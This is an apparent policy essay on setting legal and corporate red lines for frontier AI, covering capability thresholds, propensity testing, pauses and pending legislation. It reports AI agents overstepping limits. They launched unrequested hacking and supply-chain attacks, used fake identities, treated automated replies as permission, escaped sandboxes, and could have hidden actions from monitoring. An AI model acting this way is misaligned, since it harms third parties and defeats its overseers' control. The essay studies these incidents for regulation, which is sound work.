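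Most of these thresholds are what lawyers call standards. A speed limit of 100 km/h is a rule because it fixes in advance what is forbidden, whereas a ban on driving unreasonably fast is a standard because it leaves the judgement until afterwards. A phrase such as "many hardened critical systems" leaves a lot of judgement to the company that wrote it. Standards are harder to game than a fixed score, but an outsider can't easily show that a company has misapplied one. Proposals for red lines often include self-replication, but OpenAI's framework sets no threshold for it and lists it only as a subject for research.

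Anthropic's February 2026 policy dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The company no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. That may be true, but a limit that depends on a competitor's position is not a red line, because its consequence is not fixed in advance. OpenAI's framework also allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

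### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

The most important test of a company threshold so far came in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyber-attack. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached that level, making it the first OpenAI model to do so.

Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate assessments, experts had it attack a well-protected browser and an operating system, and it found new ways into both.

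OpenAI continued the project after the model reached the level. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, even while a Critical model is in development. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and it kept a large training run on hold until 28 August while it tightened security. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, but at first allowed only a small group of testers to use its most advanced hacking abilities, with a programme for defenders to follow.

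Other users got a version with more refusals and more monitoring. In tests designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Because about one in twelve still got past the model, OpenAI added further filters, which also interrupt legitimate work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), when the system flags an action, ChatGPT users may have to review it, while a task running through OpenAI's API stops.

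There is a reasonable case for a restricted release. Repairing software takes the same skill as attacking it, and OpenAI was reporting the two new flaws so that maintainers could fix them. A ban on the ability would have lost that benefit, and other developers might have reached the same level a few months later anyway.

OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests, judged the safeguards and stood to profit from the release. Reaching its highest warning level delayed the release by weeks. That may have been the right decision about Astra, but a government that wants this warning level to stop a release would have to write that into law and give the decision to someone other than the developer.

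### Why propensity needs its own test

A capability line set at OpenAI's Critical level would not have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from taking part in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had rated Sol only High. Sol was still capable enough to do damage, and its propensity to attack a company nobody had asked it to attack mattered as much as its skill.

AISI got some evidence on propensity by accident. In late July 2026, while running a hacking exercise with seven models, it found that agents had targeted real people and organisations on the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), this happened in 10 of the 122 runs: 9 of the 43 with Claude Mythos 5, 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models.

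In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Nine of 43 runs is about 21%, but that figure is not a reliable estimate of how Mythos 5 usually behaves. Some agents left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. A mistake in the instructions sometimes led an agent to believe it could not solve the task without going out of bounds. AISI had also given the agents open internet access and disabled the developers' safety filters. OpenAI notes that nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use the internet.

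In September, AISI reported a more deliberate test, with a simulated internet and the safety filters again off. In 29.2% of runs, GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit it to certain local systems. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

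These percentages count completed attacks, so they partly measure skill, and a weaker model that tried and failed would score zero. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models, so skill is probably not the whole explanation.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models the other way round. OpenAI gave them the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the benchmark behind the Hugging Face attack, along with an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol, run without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also found Astra much less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in ordinary office settings.

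Both sets of results could be right. OpenAI designed its test around an incident it had already studied, and a model may learn to avoid one kind of misconduct without avoiding another. A legal limit on propensity would therefore have to name the situations that testers must use, and regulators would have to keep adding new ones. All such results are weaker because a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently in real use.

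A model that never misbehaves in 300 independent tests could still have a true misbehaviour rate as high as about 1%. At that rate, about 300 of 30,000 agents running at once would misbehave. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weak grounds for removing access limits from a model that could do severe damage.

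## Where to put the line when current systems may already be past it

Anyone drawing a capability line in December 2026 has to decide what happens to systems such as GPT-6 Astra, which has already reached OpenAI's highest warning level for hacking. A line below current capabilities would force companies to withdraw some systems. A line at the current level would freeze capabilities, and a line above it would leave a safety margin.

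### Three places for the line

The best reason to withdraw existing systems is that some have already done harm. Agents from four developers broke into outside organisations in 2026, and waiting will not make those agents safer. But withdrawal would also take the same models away from programmers who rely on them and from defenders who use them to find and repair software flaws.

A freeze takes nothing away from current users and gives researchers a fixed set of systems to study. One version appears in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The government would require companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers, leaving none for training new ones. The group thinks this could begin with almost no preparation, but regards it as a stopgap.

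The main drawback of a freeze is losing whatever better systems would have done for medicine, energy or anything else. Investors have also bet heavily on those systems, and roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on hopes for AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A freeze on models would not fully freeze their abilities, because a better harness can make the same model more capable. The AI Futures Project adds that companies might stockpile training data for the day the freeze ends.

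A line set above what current systems can do takes nothing away from users today and leaves time to build tests and institutions. Many people in the industry seem to want something like this. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause" but want the option of slowing down later.

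The AI Futures Project gives another reason to save most of the delay for later. More capable systems carry more risk, but they can also help more with safety research, so an extra month with them is worth more. The group is confident that strict limits should apply by the time companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. The members disagree about whether strict limits should start now.

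Waiting lets developers keep moving towards the danger, and it requires someone to measure accurately how close they are. By the time everyone agrees that a system has reached the chosen milestone, it may have passed a more dangerous one.

### What two years of delay would do

Obama expected serious federal regulation to take at least a couple of years. Models' time horizons (the length of task they complete half the time) could grow a great deal in that period. A horizon that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(24/*d*) in two years.

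| Doubling time | Whose estimate | Growth in 24 months | What a 16-hour horizon would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR, for 2019 to 2025 | About 11-fold | About 170 hours, or a month of full-time work |
| 4 months | Anthropic, in June 2026 | 64-fold | About 1,000 hours, or six months of work |
| 89 days | METR in January 2026, for the period since 2024 | Nearly 300-fold | About 4,700 hours, or more than two years of work |

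Anthropic used the four-month figure in *When AI builds itself*, its account of how AI contributes to its own development. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* credits METR with the measurement. Any of the three rates could change. Shortages of chips or electricity could slow progress, and AI that contributes to AI research could speed it up.

Even the slowest rate creates a problem for a freeze. If Congress set the limit at today's level and the law took effect two years later, companies would by then have sold systems far above the limit and would have to withdraw them en masse. Legislators could avoid this by applying the limit from the day they announce it, as governments sometimes do with tax changes. Otherwise, they need to set the limit well above today's level and accept whatever happens as systems approach it.

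### How large a margin would have to be

Suppose a law sets the line at a horizon of 160 hours, a figure chosen only for illustration. That is ten times the 16 hours METR estimated for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, which seems to leave plenty of room.

Inspectors test models every four months, and horizons double in that time, so a developer that barely passes one test could have a system with twice the horizon by the next. Inspectors therefore have to act at 80 hours, half the limit. Their measurements are also uncertain. METR's interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, so the true horizon could be about 3.4 times the measured one. To allow for this, inspectors would have to act at a measured horizon of about 23 hours, which is 80 divided by 3.4.

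The 23-hour threshold lies inside METR's interval for Mythos Preview, so inspectors could not confidently tell whether that model, from the spring, was above or below it. At the assumed rate of growth, a measured horizon would rise from 16 to 23 hours in a little over two months, so the alarm would have gone off by the summer of 2026.

The general formula is

alarm = line ÷ (2^(*i*/*d*) × *e*),

where *i* is the time between tests, *d* is the doubling time and *e* is the factor by which a test may understate the true horizon. With a doubling time of 89 days, the alarm falls to 18 hours. Continuous testing would raise the original 23 hours to about 47, whereas perfectly accurate tests every four months would raise it to 80. A government with a limited budget should therefore probably spend it on better tests before more frequent ones.

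An early alarm also stops some systems that are far below the line. If the test overestimates by as much as METR's interval allows, a model measured at 23 hours has a true horizon of about 12. Its developer could fairly object, and regulators would be under pressure to shrink the margin.

### The withdrawals and pauses of 2026

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one withdrawal that the US government forced. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model for selected defenders, with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. When the government learned of this, it imposed export controls on both models on 12 June.

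The order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and general access returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

The withdrawal probably removed little danger. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and every model it tested could reproduce the one working demonstration of an attack. The company had an obvious interest in that finding. It also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts harmless programming work more often.

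The conditions for Fable 5's return were vague. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards. With a red line and a test fixed in advance, both sides would have had to improvise less.

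OpenAI's pauses were voluntary. The first, a two-week training pause after the Hugging Face attack, has ended, and so has the hold on its largest planned run. Among other changes, OpenAI improved its monitoring. Профиль's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports OpenAI's estimate that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored models use.

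A second pause began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and stopped using them with tools, even internally. It then had teams of agents attack its own defences. In a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the company acknowledged that the agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through flaws it had not known about.

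OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, with internet access barred. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that, in an earlier review, METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

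In late September, OpenAI also indefinitely postponed the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever released GPT-6.1 to the public, but AISI has since tested a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the delay a good decision in an NPR interview (WBOI, *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*). She added that there is no settled science of safe development, so each company weighs the evidence in its own way, under pressure from competitors to hurry. The pauses support her point, because although eleven days was enough to find and repair holes in a sandbox, OpenAI itself decided when to stop and when its repairs were good enough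 to continue.

### Why access is easier to withdraw than ability

Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 because the model ran on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. Users could send it requests but never had a copy of it.

For open-weight models, a capability line has to apply before publication, because afterwards users have their own copies and can run them without an internet connection. The developer can remove the official download and change the licence for later versions, but neither step deletes those copies. A government can make possession illegal, but it would have to find every copy to enforce the ban fully. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests, comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, so an American order against Fable 5 could not restrict it.

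Removing an ability from a model that a company still controls is also hard, because defenders need the same skills as attackers. Developers can train a model to refuse and put filters around it, but the model still has the ability. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to people who try to get around its safeguards.

Permissions are outside the model, so people can change them quickly. When OpenAI resumed training in October, its models no longer had internet access, though they were presumably as skilled at hacking as before. Owners of the systems that agents interact with can also cut permissions. For example, a bank can refuse payments from an agent whatever model it runs on, including an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw.

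Permissions are therefore the best place to set an immediate limit, but they are not a permanent substitute for limits on ability. Restricting an agent's permissions only works if the agent cannot regain them, and OpenAI's own agents got through barriers that its engineers had just strengthened.

### AI research led by AI

Obama's reported red line covers self-improving agents, and Anthropic has published a measure of how far its own research has moved toward them. The share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude leads work if it can complete a complex task from a simple human instruction while people supervise. Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης* notes that Anthropic found no case of Claude working without a person in the process.

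Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling in its overall pace of progress, but a company can hand over a good deal of its research to AI before its progress doubles in speed. If Claude led 26% of the work and did it instantly, while everything else took as long as before, the whole would take 74% of the original time, and progress would be about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because agents can also do extra work that people would never have attempted.

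A red line is hard to place on this rise. Zero would be the clearest limit, the kind Schelling favoured, but Claude was already writing more than 80% of Anthropic's new code by May. The other clear limit is full automation, with no people involved. By then it may be too late to intervene, and a company could stay just short of the limit by keeping one person to approve the results. Any percentage in between is arbitrary, and a line at 10% would have gone from far off to already crossed within six months.

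The percentage would also be easy to dispute. Anthropic had a version of Claude rate the work using an outside company's scoring system, and people checked the results. A developer that had to stop at 30% would have a strong incentive to describe more of its projects as human-led.

A waiting period avoids much of this difficulty. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Inspectors would check when a model finished training and when it first worked on its successor. They would not need to determine who led the research, though they would still have to decide which work counts as AI research.

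The length of the wait matters a great deal. If time horizons double every four months, the newest model's horizon is almost five times as long as that of a nine-month-old model. With a 90-day wait it is about 1.7 times as long, and with a 14-day wait only 8% longer. The rule also adjusts to the danger, because if AI improves slowly, an older model is nearly as useful and users lose little by waiting.

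### Pacing or a fixed line

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive made the best-known case for slowing down without stopping (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly behaved swarm could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

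According to International Business Times UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, cybersecurity experts have questioned that scenario because the internet consists of many separate systems and a botnet of AI agents would need a lot of computing power. But agents could do great damage without taking over everything, for example by disabling a few large cloud providers.

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers could use the time to study how to control dangerous models. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for that research to yield much. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study those problems directly.

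His plan starts with independent evaluators working inside each company, followed by coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then agreements with authoritarian governments where possible. He also wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China does not overtake the United States in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

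In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) also proposes laws on risk assessment, auditing and embedded evaluators, as well as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

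Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In June, Marcus had dismissed Anthropic's talk of a slowdown as "cost-free" rhetoric before a share offering. The delay does cost something, but investors seemed untroubled, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement.

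Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks slowing AI development is not enough. He compares it to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver has to stop because nobody knows where the edge is. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he likens the 14-day wait to slowing to 85 km/h.

The arithmetic supports him on the 14-day wait, but less so on the proposed law. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the take-off of self-improvement from the dangerous level. If each wait delayed progress by its full length, Anthropic's promised 14-day waits would add 84 days in total, while the law's waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei hopes for. The real delay would be shorter, because companies would keep working with their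 older models during each wait.

Häggström's image also leaves out whether a driver who slows down in fog can see signs of the edge before reaching it. The Hugging Face attack was arguably such a sign, as it alarmed the industry and did limited damage. The next warning may not be as mild, and a company may not recognise it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Amodei doesn't explain how he would discover that Anthropic could no longer build AI safely.

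The disagreement is largely about how much risk would remain after a slowdown. Amodei thinks the right choices can make it very small. The AI Futures Project supposes, as an illustration, a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover at full speed, and about 40% if the United States slows down carefully while staying ahead of China. The group admits that this is enormous compared with the risk regulators allow for aircraft. If the remaining risk is near 40%, reaching the same point more slowly is not good enough, and the case for a fixed line is strong.

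The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, since Chinese companies learn a good deal from American models and methods. A fixed line that halted only American companies would therefore gain about a year. Neither government seemed receptive to Amodei's proposal in September. Trump answered it with "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

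A speed limit and a fixed line can work together, as an older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, describes. Its strictest version would legally require developers to run set tests, pause if they discover dangerous capabilities, and resume only once they meet certain safety thresholds. A speed limit could give regulators time to build those tests, but without a fixed line it would only delay the arrival of a dangerous system.

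## How laws and bills describe autonomous behaviour that crosses a line

To slow AI development or forbid part of it, legislators have to define what an AI system must not do or become. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that touch on autonomous behaviour, and members of the US Congress proposed several more in 2026. None of the three existing laws makes it illegal for an AI system to act alone. The US proposal closest to a flat prohibition is a ban on superintelligence, which concerns a system's ability rather than its autonomy.

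### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country. Its central term is "catastrophic risk". In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), this means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

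- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

This definition determines what developers must write about and report, but SB 53 does not forbid the acts it lists. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. A catastrophe caused by a developer's model would not itself violate SB 53, although failing to report it would.

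California also requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, but lets them set their own thresholds. If a company promised in its framework to halt development at a certain capability, continuing past that point would break state law. But the company may change the promise, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and requires the same frameworks as California does, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*.

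California and New York both considered banning the release of dangerous models, but neither ban became law. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in its June 2025 version of RAISE, but a later amendment removed it. Even these bans were standards rather than rules, because a court would have had to decide afterwards which risks were unreasonable.

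### The European Union

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited certain AI practices since February 2025. The version adopted in 2024 lists eight, including inferring employees' emotions at work, building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet, and manipulating people in ways that cause them significant harm. Some of the bans have exceptions. For example, police may use live face recognition in public places to search for a missing person.

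These bans all concern what people use AI for. An employer that infers its workers' emotions breaks the law whether a manager reads each result or an agent handles everything alone. An agent that breaks into a company's server is not engaging in any of the eight banned practices, however little supervision it has. The Act does not ban any level of autonomy. Its definition of an AI system covers systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", but this only helps to determine which software the Act covers.

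Another part of the Act, on general-purpose models, also covers loss of control. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful models have had to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code lists loss of control as one of four risks that they must always examine, and describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its list of possible causes includes deception, self-replication and self-improvement.

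Developers who sign the code promise to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. This commitment could stop a project, but each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

### The bills in Congress

Members of the House introduced the two most detailed American bills on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require certain companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a "covered incident". Moran had introduced a bill in June that would require developers to report safety incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

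The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require safety frameworks and outside audits. The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) adds that the bill would bar states from imposing new duties of the same kind, a clause aimed at the California and New York laws and a similar one in Illinois.

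The Stop Rogue AI Act, a lighter proposal from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would give the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to write standards for finding, verifying and controlling agents. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push federal contractors to meet them, according to an Axios report on Lawler's website (Office of Rep. Mike Lawler, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The report also describes a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would have independent bodies vet companies that sell agents.

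Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced a proposed ban on superintelligence on 3 September. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, called it "forthcoming legislation", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the full text was not yet out. A short summary gives the main definitions.

Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were revising a bill that Thune and Klobuchar first introduced in 2023. The 2023 version sorted AI systems by use and set the strictest duties for those that make decisions in areas such as criminal justice and critical infrastructure. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, unnamed sources quoted by Politico said the new drafts would make companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms.

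| Law or bill | What it does | Whom it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Triggers duties to plan and report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Triggers duties to plan and report | Much the same developers, if their models are developed, deployed or operating in New York | Enacted, in effect from 1 January 2027 |
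| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Forbids certain uses | Anyone who sells or uses AI for them in the EU | In force since February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Triggers duties to assess and reduce risk | Developers of models with systemic risk | In force since August 2025 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Triggers a duty to keep a means of shutdown, and allows shutdown orders | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from very expensive systems | Introduced July 2026 |
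| FRONTIER Act | Triggers duties to plan, report and undergo audits, and allows emergency orders | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger companies | Introduced July 2026 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Asks for standards | Organisations that use agents, mostly on a voluntary basis | Announced September 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Forbids development and deployment | Any person or entity | Announced September 2026 |
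| Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz measure | Would make companies responsible for mitigating harm | AI companies, with details unsettled | In draft, September 2026 |

The FRONTIER Act was still waiting in two House committees in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Accounts conflict on whether the Stop Rogue AI Act has been introduced. WLRN listed it in mid-September as not yet formally introduced, while IANS reported on 21 September that its sponsors had introduced it. Lieu wanted Congress to pass his bill "this year" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI kill switch bill*, 2026), but the House recessed in September until after the midterm elections, leaving only a few weeks of work before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Its sponsors can reintroduce it in the new Congress, but it has to start from the beginning.

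### Defining the line by result

Some laws and bills define the line by the amount of harm that results. SB 53 sets the threshold at 50 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. One of the triggers in the Kill Switch Act is unintended conduct by an AI system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

Although the Kill Switch Act sets lower figures, some incidents could meet California's figure without triggering the Act. Suppose an agent disrupts the records of a chain of hospitals, and 60 patients are seriously injured but none die. That would meet California's figure, but it would meet the federal one only if the economic damage reached $100 million, because the bill counts deaths and not injuries. If an agent instead closed a port for a week and cost its customers $300 million in lost trade, the federal trigger would apply. California's definition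 would not, because it requires damage to property or loss of property, and in a far larger amount.

Courts are used to counting deaths and financial losses, and a threshold based on results applies however the system caused the harm, so nobody has to work out what the system was trying to do. But a threshold of actual harm is met only after the harm has happened. It excludes every near miss, including the Hugging Face attack, which killed nobody and probably did far less than $100 million in damage.

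California's SB 53 avoids this delay by counting the risk of harm as well as the harm itself, but someone must then estimate the risk. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 100,000 people amounts to 100 expected deaths, twice the number in the statute. People could disagree about whether such a chance is "material", because the statute doesn't specify a probability.

The FRONTIER Act adds a second judgement by having auditors check whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh it. A red line would hold even when the expected benefits are large, though weighing risks against benefits is a reasonable way to regulate medicines. A company could also argue that a model's chance of curing cancer justifies a good deal of danger. The Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz drafts, as Politico described them, would also leave room for argument over how much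 mitigation is enough.

### Defining the line by conduct

A definition based on a system's conduct can apply before anyone is hurt, but it is hard to write one that is neither vague nor too broad.

SB 53's phrase "no meaningful human oversight" resembles the "meaningful human control" that campaigners against autonomous weapons proposed, and likewise leaves "meaningful" undefined. It is therefore unclear whether the phrase covers a programmer who clicks through nearly every permission prompt. A narrower rule can be more exact. Representatives Juan Ciscomani and Ted Lieu proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would require human control of any nuclear launch. Fox News' *Experts warn artificial intelligence could lead to 'extinction'* reports that the amendment defines this control as people having the final say over targets, including when, where and how a weapon hits them.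 Legislators could be that specific because they were regulating one act, whereas an office agent may do thousands of different things in a week.

California also ties conduct to harm. An agent's unsupervised theft counts towards a catastrophic risk only if the incident could reach the 50-person or $1 billion level, so a $10 million theft would not qualify. Loss of control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes "death or bodily injury".

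The FRONTIER Act copies much of California's wording but leaves out those last few words, so a developer would have to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the act, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident require no harm. This would improve early warning, but the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer might argue that an agent it stopped after an hour was never out of control.

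The Kill Switch Act does define it. A "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill gives four examples:

- disobeying instructions where critical infrastructure or something else important is at stake
- changing operating rules or safety restrictions without authorisation
- subverting a mechanism for monitoring or shutdown
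- gaining unauthorised access to its own model weights, the trained parameters that anyone would need to run a copy

The examples are fairly precise, and an investigator could look for most of them in an agent's logs. But they follow the word "including", so they do not limit the general definition, which has no minimum level of harm. If a fraudster hid an instruction in a supplier's email and the furniture maker's agent followed it, the agent would be pursuing a goal its operator never intended. Under a literal reading of the definition, a misdirected payment of €4,900 would count as loss of control. The bill relies on officials to respond in proportion. A better draft would make the four examples the whole definition and let Congress add to them.

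An incident is also covered, even without harm, if a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down or conceals a "capability, intention, or action" from monitoring. An investigator can compare an agent's actions with its logs, but intentions are much harder to establish, as the differing accounts of the July agents' aims show.

The bill counts all these incidents only if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Developers need some such exemption, because otherwise a test of whether a model would resist shutdown could trigger a shutdown order. But Anadolu Agency points out that the July attack happened during an evaluation, so the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it. California's exemption is narrower, covering only deception of the developer in an evaluation designed to provoke that behaviour.

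A list of forbidden conduct can also be incomplete. The definitions in SB 53, the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act do not mention self-improvement, which is half of Obama's reported red line. They do not name self-replication either, though the Kill Switch Act comes closest with its example of a system that obtains its own weights, which is one step towards making a copy.

The Stop Rogue AI Act could help expose conduct that would otherwise go unnoticed and unpunished. Its standards would cover a continuous inventory of an organisation's agents and tamper-proof logs of what they do. Gottheimer said that the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent", as IANS reported. Lawler argued that "a pause is not a safeguard", because pausing development does nothing to find the agents already on a hospital's network. A rule against agents exceeding their authority is also of little use to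 a hospital that doesn't know which agents it has. But identifying an agent doesn't stop it from crossing a line, and an agent using stolen credentials would not be acting under its own identity.

### Defining the line by ability

The planned ban on superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would apply before a system had done anything. The bill defines superintelligence as either any system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over a wide range of tasks, or any system able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

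The first definition sets a much lower bar than the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which concerned AI that would outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It covers any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. The summary does not specify whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert. Current models already do better than most people on a wide range of written tests, so on a literal reading the ban might cover products on sale today. If the sponsors want the ban to apply only to systems more capable than current ones, they will have to specify the tasks and the human standard.

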